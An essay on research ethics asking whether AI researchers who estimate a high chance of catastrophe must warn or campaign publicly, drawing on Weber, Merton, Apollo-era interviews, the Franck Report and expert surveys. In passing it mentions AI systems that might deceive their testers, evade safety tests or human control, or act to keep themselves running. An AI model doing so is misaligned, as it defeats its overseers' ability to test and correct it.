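# Whether researchers who believe catastrophe is likely have a duty to advocate publicly

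## What is being asked of researchers

Research ethics includes the question of whether scientists have a duty to speak publicly about dangers that come out of their own field. Physicists faced it over nuclear weapons and climate scientists over global warming. In the last few years it has become pressing for people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them think AI could kill everyone. A researcher who puts the chance of that above one in ten has to decide what to say and to whom. She could go to her employer, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or the newspapers, and her duties to each may differ.

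In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that both were racing to build systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or marketing before Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Neither interpretation addresses whether he owed it to anyone to speak publicly.

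### Four acts under one word

People who say that researchers should "advocate" can mean at least four things. The least demanding is answering truthfully when someone asks. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the methods behind current AI, did this on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that he said a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that he confirmed the phrasing when the programme checked it with him. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the figure, and a truthful answer needs to include that uncertainty.

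Reporting means going, unasked and usually in private, to an employer or a regulator who could do something about the danger. Warning the public means telling people that the danger exists and how likely one thinks it is, without urging any particular response. Campaigning for a policy, which is advocacy in the strict sense, means urging a particular course of action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this in Time magazine in 2023, when he called for air strikes to destroy the data centres of countries that broke limits on computing power.

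People often combine warnings with judgements about what should be allowed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it "is not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that could evade human control, and that such models were on the horizon. His second remark is a warning, while the first goes further by judging what people ought to allow, though it doesn't propose a specific law or limit.

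A researcher can have a duty to answer questions honestly without having a duty to report a danger, and can have a duty to report it without having to publicize it. Suppose a chemist tests a town's water for the company that supplies it and finds a solvent at a level she thinks is dangerous. If a resident asks her whether the water is safe, she must not say yes, because that would be lying, and this would be true even if she had learned of the solvent by accident. She also has a separate duty to tell the company, because it doesn't know about the solvent and can shut off the supply. If the company does so that afternoon and tells its customers why, she has no duty to contact the newspapers.

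Suppose instead that the company and the regulator both do nothing with her results. People are now drinking the water, and it is hard to see how she could decently keep quiet. But it doesn't follow that she has to campaign for a new filtration plant rather than a new well. To do that, she would need a view on cost, engineering and what the town will accept, none of which her tests measure.

Each further act, then, requires an additional assumption. Reporting assumes that someone can act and doesn't yet know about the risk. Warning the public assumes that the people in charge have failed to act, or won't, and that the public could act on the warning. Campaigning requires a view about which remedy is best and some reason to think that one's own effort would help bring it about.

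An AI researcher who reports a concern internally may be telling the employer something it already knows. The chemist's company learns about the solvent from her, whereas Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has himself told Axios that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are locked in a race anyway. A researcher there who gave Amodei an estimate of 10% would tell him nothing new, though a dangerous result from a particular test would be different. If reporting to an employer achieves so little, any duty to report quickly becomes mainly a duty to tell regulators and the public.

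Warning that a technology is dangerous differs from campaigning to stop it, because the case for stopping it also depends on other beliefs, such as whether a halt is feasible, whether a rival country would honour it, and what the technology might cure in the meantime. Two people can agree on the danger and disagree about any of these. Still, a warning is seldom neutral in its effects. A person who hears that a technology has a one in ten chance of killing everybody will conclude that someone should stop it, and the speaker knows this. This gives some force to the objection that the line between warning and campaigning is too fine to matter.

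### Permission, duty, and whose duty it is

Much of the dispute about scientists in politics is over whether a scientist may take a public side without betraying the standards of science. Even if scientists may do so, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to. If campaigning is only permissible, a researcher who campaigns does nothing wrong, and neither does a colleague who would rather get on with her experiments. Someone who claims that there is a duty to campaign is claiming that the colleague is at fault.

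Nobody can have a duty, all things considered, to do something impermissible. So anyone who holds that scientists must keep out of policy must also either deny that they have a duty to campaign or say that they have it as citizens rather than as scientists.

Duties also differ in whether anything can outweigh them. A duty to warn is an obligation to alert those in danger, or someone able to protect them, and it arises from what a person knows or has helped to cause. On most views it can be outweighed. A promise of confidentiality might count against it, as might the risk that the details of a warning would help someone do harm, or the loss of a job in which the researcher could reduce the danger herself. But a researcher who has this duty still needs a reason to stay silent. The best candidate for a duty that nothing outweighs is the much narrower duty not to tell the public that the danger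 is negligible when one privately puts it at one in ten. A duty to campaign could hardly be of this sort, since campaigning can take up any amount of a person's time and she has other things she ought to do.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises in Czech a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, that show how people weigh these considerations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Nanda's reason supports staying, but it would justify silence only if he would lose his job for speaking, and he gave his estimate on camera while he worked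 there.

A duty to warn about AI could belong to the profession as a whole, so that a few members or a learned society could fulfil it for everyone. Calling an ambulance for a man who has collapsed in the street works this way, because once one bystander has called, the others needn't. But bystanders often assume that someone else has already called, and researchers could make the same mistake. An ambulance also comes as fast for one caller as for fifty, while the public may reasonably treat one alarmed scientist as an eccentric and fifty as a reason to look into it. Each additional warning therefore adds some information, so even the fiftieth researcher has a reason to speak, though a weaker one than the first had.

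### What "likely" means

"Likely" ordinarily means that something will probably happen. Some researchers' estimates are about that high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss, SMARTmania reports. But most of the estimates that set off this debate are around 10% or 20%, so for the question of duty, "likely" has to mean something closer to "far too probable to accept". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger compulsory countermeasures. There is no sharp threshold, but that may not matter much when the stakes are this high. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. A forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research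 Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which would still mean 240 million.

The slang for such an estimate is p(doom), where "p" stands for probability and "doom" for human extinction or a comparable disaster. This vague definition causes a lot of trouble. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people mean extinction, while others mean permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. A usable estimate has to specify the outcome, the period and the conditions. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's is for things going really badly, with no further definition.

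"Catastrophe" can also refer to much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks and revised their ratings over three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, and only five with practical countermeasures in place. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Reading "a 10% chance of catastrophe" here as a 10% chance of extinction would overstate the harm by several orders of magnitude.

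Axios observes that inside an AI company, a "10%" chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear an airline's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A researcher who says "ten percent" and means "I can't rule it out, and nobody knows how to measure it" should therefore state both the number and the uncertainty. Her uncertainty is a poor excuse for saying nothing, since a passenger would want to hear about even an uncertain risk of a crash. But a number with no reasoning behind it can't oblige anyone to do much, or anyone with an alarming guess would have a duty to publicize it. The strength of the duty has to depend on the quality of the reasons as well as on the size of the estimate.

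### What researchers told the surveys

How many researchers are in this position? AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed the field four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial press report. About a tenth (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

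In the survey, 1,489 people estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across the three versions of the question, the mean estimate was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving 10% or more and 26% giving 25% or more. On the general version, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

The previous round, in 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general version, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So the median doubled while the mean hardly moved. The doubling looks less dramatic given that people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%. Only 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or higher, and the pooled median would have been lower if a couple of dozen people had answered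 differently. Grace and Sandkühler's paper on the 2023 round reports that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked.

Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so alarmed researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 round, answers this concern fairly well. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. However, the 2023 response rate was 15%, so this evidence applies only partly to the later round. Selection can certainly affect results. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question fell in the 40% to 60% band. The AI Impacts sample also probably underrepresents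 researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. This gap is harder to correct, and it concerns the researchers whose duty is most in dispute.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the extinction question was framed. AI Impacts concedes that the answers are rough guesses, but argues that they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Survey respondents only have to answer truthfully when asked, so a survey can show what a profession thinks without requiring any one member to speak out publicly.

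The same researchers did not agree on a remedy. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, at least a third of those worried respondents did not choose "slower", assuming that comparable people answered both questions. The extinction figures therefore don't show that respondents favoured a pause. More safety research had far wider support, at 72%.

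For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. About two thirds were from academics and only 9% from safety researchers, most of whom came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but none of the survey's nine statements was about speaking in public, so the result doesn't show whether respondents thought researchers should advocate. Nor does agreeing that researchers should be concerned imply a high estimate of the danger. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them held both opinions.

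Many of Field's respondents also knew little of the reasoning behind the alarm. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. A duty to warn depends partly on what a person knows. A researcher who has never encountered the argument can hardly have a duty to pass it on, though she may well have a duty to look into it.

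## 1917 to 1942: Weber and Merton on what a scientist may say as a scientist

People who think scientists should keep out of public argument often appeal to two sociologists, the German Max Weber and the American Robert Merton. Each set limits on what a person may say as a scientist, though neither told scientists to stay out of politics. Their reasons for caution apply to anyone who wants to warn the public about her own field.

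### Weber's lecture hall

Weber gave two public lectures in Munich towards the end of his life, as Tribe (2018) notes in *Max Weber's “Science as a Vocation”*. He gave the first in 1917 and published it as *Science as a Vocation* (1919). Weber thought many students wanted their professors to be leaders who would tell them how to live. Tolstoy had called science meaningless because it can't tell us what to do. Weber agreed that it can't, and tried to explain why and what use science might still have.

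Weber argued that every science rests on the assumption that certain things are worth knowing or having. In medicine, the assumption is that doctors ought to preserve life and reduce suffering. A doctor can learn from medical research how to keep a dying patient alive, but not whether she should when he begs her to let him go. A legislator can learn from legal scholarship which rule would produce the result he wants, but not whether he ought to want it. Weber thought more research wouldn't help, because people's ultimate values conflict and no observation can rank them. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the Sermon on the Mount's instruction to turn the other cheek, because one finds dignity in it and the other thinks that anyone who fails to resist evil shares the blame when it wins.

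Many philosophers reject that strong claim about values, but Weber's conclusion about science doesn't depend on it. Even if moral questions have correct answers, physicists don't learn them by studying physics.

Besides technical control and training in how to think, science can offer clarity about a choice. Suppose a student wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. A teacher can tell her what a halt would require, perhaps inspections of data centres in every country, and she may decide that she can't accept those means. He can tell her what else would probably follow, such as slower progress in medicine. If she has always said the state should never restrict research, he can point out that she can't consistently hold both views. She then has to decide for herself, and Weber calls a teacher who tries to decide for her a demagogue.

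Weber made one large exception for cases where people already agree on an end. A scientist can then argue scientifically about the means to it. This lets AI researchers say a good deal as scientists, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and whether a particular safety test would catch a dangerous system is a question about means. The exception doesn't help when the remedy requires sacrificing something else people value. No experiment on an AI system could settle how much medical progress to give up in order to lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%.

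Weber demanded that scholars not present value judgements as scientific findings, a principle known as value-freedom. They could still hold values and be open about them. Later philosophers objected that even deciding when the evidence is good enough involves a value judgement about how bad it would be to get it wrong. But Weber was mainly objecting to the cruder practice of professors teaching their politics as if it were their subject.

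Weber also objected that that professor was taking advantage of his students' position. They had to attend the course for the sake of their careers, and they had to sit in silence while he preached politics, with nobody present to answer him. A devout Catholic and a Freemason might take the same course on church and state, and the teacher owed both of them his knowledge, especially the facts that were inconvenient for their parties and for his own. He could not avoid the objection by never stating an opinion. Weber thought that letting the facts "speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to push a political position on students, presumably because they can't see who picked the facts.

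Some of Weber's colleagues thought such restraint was impossible. He granted that a teacher's sympathies will sometimes show, but argued that this doesn't excuse teachers from trying to restrain them, just as making factual mistakes doesn't excuse them from looking for the truth.

### The political meeting

Weber accepted advocacy outside the lecture hall, which people who cite him against advocacy usually leave out. He told the students that a speaker at a political meeting about democracy does not hide his standpoint, and that "to come out clearly and take a stand is one's damned duty". Words there are meant to win votes. He said a professor who wants to take part in party struggles may do so in the press, at meetings, in associations or wherever else he likes. Weber had no patience with professors who took a stand only where their opponents had to keep quiet.

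Weber's "damned duty" is to be open about where one stands, and it applies to someone who has already stood up to speak. He doesn't say that scholars have to go to the meeting. He also doubted that most of them would be much good at politics. Of a hundred professors, he said, at least ninety-nine should not claim to be leaders in practical life, since the qualities that make a good scholar are not the ones that make a good politician. So Weber lets researchers campaign if they are candid, but he gives a reason to doubt that every researcher ought to.

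Yoshua Bengio gave his judgement on dangerous AI models to Canadian parliamentarians, who were free to challenge him. Weber would not have objected, as long as Bengio didn't present the judgement as a finding of computer science. A professor who asks her own doctoral students to sign an open letter about AI is harder to defend, even if everything in the letter is true, because the students depend on her for references.

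### Two ethics and a warning that backfires

Weber gave his second lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, during the revolution that followed Germany's defeat in the First World War. He asked what people take on when they enter politics, and distinguished two ways of deciding how to act. A person who follows an ethic of conviction, which the older English translation calls an "ethic of ultimate ends", does what is right in itself and doesn't hold himself responsible for the results. If his good intentions lead to a bad result, he blames other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings, because he has no right to assume that people will be good or sensible.

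One of Weber's examples was of Germans who thought truthfulness required them to publish all the documents about the war, especially those that put the blame on their own country. Weber thought this one-sided publication would obscure the truth, because people would abuse the documents and passions would rise. He wanted people who belonged to none of the sides to investigate all of them methodically, and warned that any other procedure could do a nation damage that would take decades to repair. He objected that the people who published hadn't considered the consequences, but he wasn't recommending a cover-up.

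A warning about AI can go wrong in similar ways. An official who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone might conclude that his country should build it first. Investors may hear a sales pitch, which is how some people took Evan Hubinger's estimate. If years pass without a disaster, the public may ignore the next warning. Under an ethic of conviction, none of this counts against speaking. The researcher believes the danger is real and says so, and the official is responsible for his own decision to race. Under an ethic of responsibility, the researcher is also partly responsible for the race if she could have foreseen it.

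Silence has foreseeable results too, so this doesn't make the ethic of responsibility an argument for keeping quiet. Weber said that a politician who doesn't resist evil is responsible for its winning. The researcher needs to compare the results of speaking with those of keeping quiet, which is very hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10% without a warning. A warning has a 30% chance of bringing in rules that lower it to 8%, and a 10% chance of setting off a race that raises it to 15%. On average, the rules lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points and the race raises it by 0.5, so the warning lowers it by 0.1. With eight billion people alive, that means eight million fewer expected deaths. But if the chance of a race is 15% rather than 10%, the warning raises the risk by 0.15 points, which means twelve million more expected deaths. Nobody can tell a 10%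 chance of provoking a race from a 15% one, so researchers can't use a calculation like this to decide whether to speak.

She has more control over how she warns. She can avoid suggesting that whoever builds the technology first will win, and she can state her uncertainty, so that a decade without disaster doesn't make her look foolish. She could also press for what Weber proposed, an inquiry by people with no stake in the answer. But Weber wanted an inquiry into a war that was already over, and the catastrophe she fears may happen before an inquiry can report.

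Weber also thought that politics needs a sense of proportion, and that vanity destroys it. He called vanity an occupational disease of scholars, disagreeable but fairly harmless because it doesn't usually disturb their work. In politics, it tempts people to care more about the impression they make than about the outcome. Vanity can therefore do more damage once a researcher starts giving interviews.

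Weber refused to say when a person should follow which ethic. He suspected that nine in ten of the people who talked loudly of conviction were windbags. But he was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and still, at some point, says "Here I stand; I can do no other." For such a person, he concluded, the two ethics supplement each other. A researcher might reach that point when she puts a risk at one in ten and her employer asks her to tell the public it is negligible. Before then, she has to think about consequences, and may reasonably decide to speak later or to go to a regulator first.

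### Merton's norms

Weber told preachers to speak where others could criticise them. A voter can answer a professor who praises democracy, because she knows as well as he does what she wants from a government. She can't so easily answer one who tells her that a neural network has learned to deceive its testers. She is free to object, unlike a student in a lecture hall, but she doesn't know enough to do it.

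Merton wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) when supporters of the Nazi government were dividing science into Aryan and non-Aryan kinds. He wanted to identify the moral rules that scientists hold each other to. Nobody had codified them, so he inferred them from what scientists do, what they write about the scientific spirit and what makes them indignant.

Merton named four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or religion of the person who makes it. "Communism", as Merton called it, means that findings belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Organized skepticism means suspending judgement and examining beliefs by evidence and logic, even beliefs that a church or a government holds sacred. The fourth norm is disinterestedness.

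Merton's norm of communism has some bearing on warnings, because it makes secrecy wrong. Merton observed that scientists disapprove of a person who suppresses a discovery, even without an ulterior motive, and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who failed to communicate important work. A researcher who found that an AI system could evade its safety tests and kept this to herself would break the norm. She could satisfy it by telling other scientists, without warning the public, let alone recommending a law.

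By "disinterestedness," Merton meant a norm of science as an institution, and he made clear that scientists themselves have interests. They act from curiosity, a wish to benefit humanity and many other motives, and they compete hard to be first. He thought science is distinguished by how the institution controls these motives. A chemist who reports a result knows that fellow experts, some of them rivals, may try to verify it, so faking it would be risky even if she had no conscience. Most scientists have also absorbed the norm, so breaking it would trouble them. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, likewise reads disinterestedness as a feature of the institution rather than a trait of individual scientists.

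Merton used this to explain why fraud was, as he believed, virtually absent from science. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. After decades of fraud cases and failed replications, few would now agree that fraud is so rare. This evidence weakens his claim about rarity more than his explanation, since scrutiny can deter people only if somebody carries it out.

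The norm forbids a scientist to shape her claims to suit an interest. Consider a researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She breaks the norm if she publishes 2% because her employer is about to sell shares, or 30% because the higher figure raises more money for her campaign group, even if the campaign is a good one. She doesn't break it by publishing 10%, explaining how she got there, and adding that she would vote for a moratorium. Nothing in Merton's essay prevents a scientist from holding or stating political opinions.

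But the controls depend on checking, and no rival laboratory can repeat an estimate of the chance of extinction. The controls also don't cover test results that a company never publishes. A researcher who cites either in public is asking for trust that peer scrutiny hasn't yet justified, and she ought to say so.

Merton saw that the controls have limits. Scientists deal mainly with one another, while doctors and lawyers deal with clients, so scientists have fewer chances to exploit other people's ignorance. When scientists deal mainly with laypeople, they gain incentives to evade the rules. Laypeople trust science because its technology works, but they often can't tell a genuine scientific claim from a spurious one. Merton wrote in 1942 that, to an untrained reader, a totalitarian spokesman's pronouncements on race were much like a newspaper report of an expanding universe. The reader couldn't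 check either, and might well find the claims about race more plausible. The false doctrine gained prestige from the "borrowed authority of science".

Real scientists can take part in something similar. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, among them Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country's war. In the dispute that followed, German, French and English scientists accused the enemy's researchers of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton complained that these scientists "arrayed their political selves in the garb of scientists". He objected to presenting political views as scientific ones and to judging research by the nationality of the people who did it, neither of which Planck had to do to be a patriot.

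### What the Moon scientists told Mitroff

Ian Mitroff, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed more than forty scientists from the Apollo missions, four times each over about three years. He reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased observer. Many also thought commitment did some good. Getting data from the Moon meant fighting bureaucracies as well as physical problems, and one scientist said nobody would have the energy for it without commitment. Another said that without bias, many sides of an argument would never get a hearing.

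Mitroff also asked which scientists were most attached to their theories, and the same three names kept coming up. Their colleagues rated these three as biased, aggressive, and outstandingly creative. They also thought the three had hardly changed their positions as the Apollo data came in.

In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff argued that scientists also honour a set of counter-norms, which oppose the familiar norms of science. Under interestedness, the counter-norm to disinterestedness, a scientist's close colleagues expect him to serve their "special communities of interest", such as the informal circle he works with (quoted in Gilmore, *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, 2023). The counter-norm to open communication makes secrecy a moral necessity, because secrecy protects a person's discoveries. Mitroff thought that science needed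 both sets. In a passage that Phil Davis posted to a mailing list, Mitroff says that each norm restrains the others, and that science would probably collapse if any of them went unrestrained.

These interviews refute the picture of the scientist without passions, but Merton had never relied on that picture, so they don't refute him. One of Mitroff's scientists accepted failures of objectivity but not cheating. He said a good scientist looks for ways to defend his theory but will change it if enough evidence goes against it. Partisans who test each other's claims in this way are fairly close to what Merton described.

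The three stubborn theorists are more of a problem for him, since scrutiny by their peers apparently didn't change their minds. It may still have stopped the rest of the field from adopting their errors. But Mitroff studied only one small field, which one of his interviewees called untypical because theorists dominated it. He also conceded that many of the reasons people gave for valuing commitment might be rationalizations. And being devoted to a theory of the Moon's origin isn't the same as taking a side on a policy, so the interviews provide little evidence about political advocacy.

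A scientist told Mitroff that nobody really listens to neutral statements, so the statements "you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in". This may do little harm among specialists, who know the habit and can discount for it, but newspaper readers don't know about it and so can't. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but says 20% to get attention breaks the norm of disinterestedness, even if she does it to save lives and her colleagues all do the same.

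Later surveys found weaker support for disinterestedness than for the other norms. In a survey of British academics by Macfarlane and Chen, described in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, disinterestedness was the least popular norm, and 37% of natural scientists supported expressing views in public. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a small majority of researchers said that people should change their research interests to get funding, and a larger majority said that personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work. Neither answer shows that these researchers would distort a result, since someone who moves into AI safety because a foundation pays for it, or because she is frightened, can still report her findings honestly.

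### Do Weber and Merton forbid public advocacy?

It is a misreading of Weber and Merton to say that they forbid scientists to advocate publicly. Weber expressly allowed professors to take sides in the press and at meetings. Merton's essay begins with scientists who had thought of themselves as independent of society until attacks on science forced them out of their isolation. He called what replaced it "realistic participation in the revolutionary conflict of cultures", which suggests he did not consider it a lapse.

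But an opponent of advocacy can accept all this and still use Merton's point about laypeople to argue against Weber's permission. Weber lets the professor campaign in the newspapers as long as he does it as a citizen. Yet the newspaper probably printed his article because he is a professor, and many readers believe him for the same reason. Adding "I speak only as a citizen" doesn't change why they are listening. When a computer scientist calls for a moratorium on AI, she knows that her readers may give her opinion of the moratorium the trust she has earned only on computing, so she is using the authority of science for a judgement that science can't support.

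The argument is stronger because scientists share a reputation. A researcher who uses it to promote her cause may help that cause, but all scientists suffer if the public comes to see science as one more party. Roger Pielke, an environmental studies professor at the University of Colorado, had a similar fear. In "Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?", a review of Pielke's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bruce Smith quotes his worry that when people fight political battles in the language of science, the result is gridlock and science counts for less in making policy.

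Smith was not convinced, because he thought society supports science for its learning and the useful findings it expects, rather than for scientists' policy advice. He added that politicians assume everyone has an interest and are untroubled by it. At a conference in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist, because a lobbyist who gave them inaccurate information would ruin his reputation.

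Merton would have recognized this, although the lobbyist has a declared interest. The staff directors trusted him because they could punish him if he misled them, which is some evidence that openly taking a side needn't destroy trust. But this is one anecdote, and congressional staff can check on a lobbyist over many years, which a newspaper reader can't do with a scientist. Neither Smith nor the passage he quotes gives any data on how advocacy affects public trust, so the size of the loss of trust is a guess.

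The argument from borrowed authority shows that a scientist who campaigns should be careful, but I don't think it shows that she should abstain.

She can say what her research supports, and then, separately, what she would do about it and why a colleague who accepts the same findings might disagree. Readers can't easily make that separation themselves, and some will still confuse her findings with her recommendation. But if she says nothing, they will hear about the moratorium from other people, including some who claim the authority of science with much less right to it.

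The argument also has much less force against warnings. A computer scientist who warns that a system may escape human control, and says how sure she is, speaks with authority she has earned in her own subject. An estimate of the chance of extinction is a harder case, because it depends partly on her subject and partly on how governments and companies will behave, which she may have learned little about from her research.

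None of this amounts to a duty to warn. Weber's ethic of responsibility comes closest, since it holds a person answerable for the foreseeable results of keeping quiet, but he was writing about politicians. Both men worried mostly about people who claimed too much in the name of science, and neither discussed a scientist who knows of a danger and tells nobody. Merton later added a footnote to his essay observing that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into awareness of the social consequences of their work.

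## 1945 to 1981: The duty to warn, from atomic scientists to engineering ethics

Two months before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, seven scientists told the government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be a mistake. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb. They said they had a duty to speak, which was more than Weber or Merton had asked of scientists.

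### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the atomic bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff the next day, and a flurry of activity followed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Franck, a physicist and refugee from Germany, chaired a committee that finished its report on 11 June.

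Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States couldn't remain the only country with the bomb. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. A surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race at once, and few governments would then believe that Americans wanted the weapon banned. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. For the longer term, the report suggested international control, either by rationing uranium ore or by accounting for every pound mined.

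The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the committee's forecast of three or four years was good. It was less accurate about the bomb's power. It thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the one that destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945 was about that powerful.

Franck and colleagues admitted that they couldn't speak with authority on national or international policy. But the war had made them a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They inferred a duty to urge the government to recognize the political problems and have them studied. This is close to a duty to warn, because it leaves the remedy open. They also said that their knowledge of the science and their long thought about its political effects obliged them to suggest solutions. This further duty needs more support, because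 they had learned of the danger by working on the bomb, which gave them no special knowledge of how Stalin would respond to a demonstration in the desert.

The Chicago scientists also argued that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but that they themselves could not, because nuclear power was far more dangerous than any earlier invention. This argument is incomplete, since the size of a danger shows that somebody should give a warning, but not who. The better reason for the Chicago scientists to speak is that they had helped create the danger, and hardly anyone outside the project knew enough to speak instead.

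The committee made its case in secret. The surviving original is the second of six copies and cites the Espionage Act on its first page. The report still angered the project's authorities, and a military censor inked out parts of it. In the terms used earlier, the committee was reporting a danger to people who could act on it. Those people already knew about the bomb but may have given less thought to the arms race that would follow. It is hard to blame the committee for not speaking publicly, since telling the newspapers would have revealed a secret weapon in wartime, which was a crime and might have led to deaths.

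### The scientists who disagreed

The Interim Committee's own Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Five days after Franck's committee finished, the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that its members had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power.

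Yet in the same two pages the panel recommended direct military use, because it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and proposed telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon first. So both groups gave political advice while disclaiming political authority, though the panel had the better excuse, since the government had asked for its opinion.

The two groups knew much of the same physics but made opposite recommendations. Compton and colleagues thought scientists disagreed partly because they had different aims. In their view, supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons, while supporters of military use cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. If scientists had a duty to campaign for whatever policy they thought best, Franck and Fermi would have had to campaign against each other. Their duties would still be consistent,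 because each would owe the public his own honest advice. A duty to warn wouldn't have divided them, since both groups could have agreed to tell the government that other countries would soon have the bomb.

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, next tried to reach the President. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade the American government to look into a bomb, so few people had contributed more to the danger. On 17 July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, according to the text in *The Atomic Bomb*, a teaching guide. The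 petition was advocacy rather than a warning, since Truman already knew what the bomb could do.

Szilard based the petition on morality rather than expertise. In a letter asking for support, printed by Atomic Archive as *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he granted that there were many arguments from expediency on both sides but said the petition rested on purely moral considerations. According to the introduction to *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he also argued that scientists who kept silent would have far less excuse than the Germans whom everyone blamed for not protesting against the Nazis. Silence is harder to justify when speaking out carries less risk, and a physicist in Chicago mainly risked annoying his superiors, while a German who protested risked his life.

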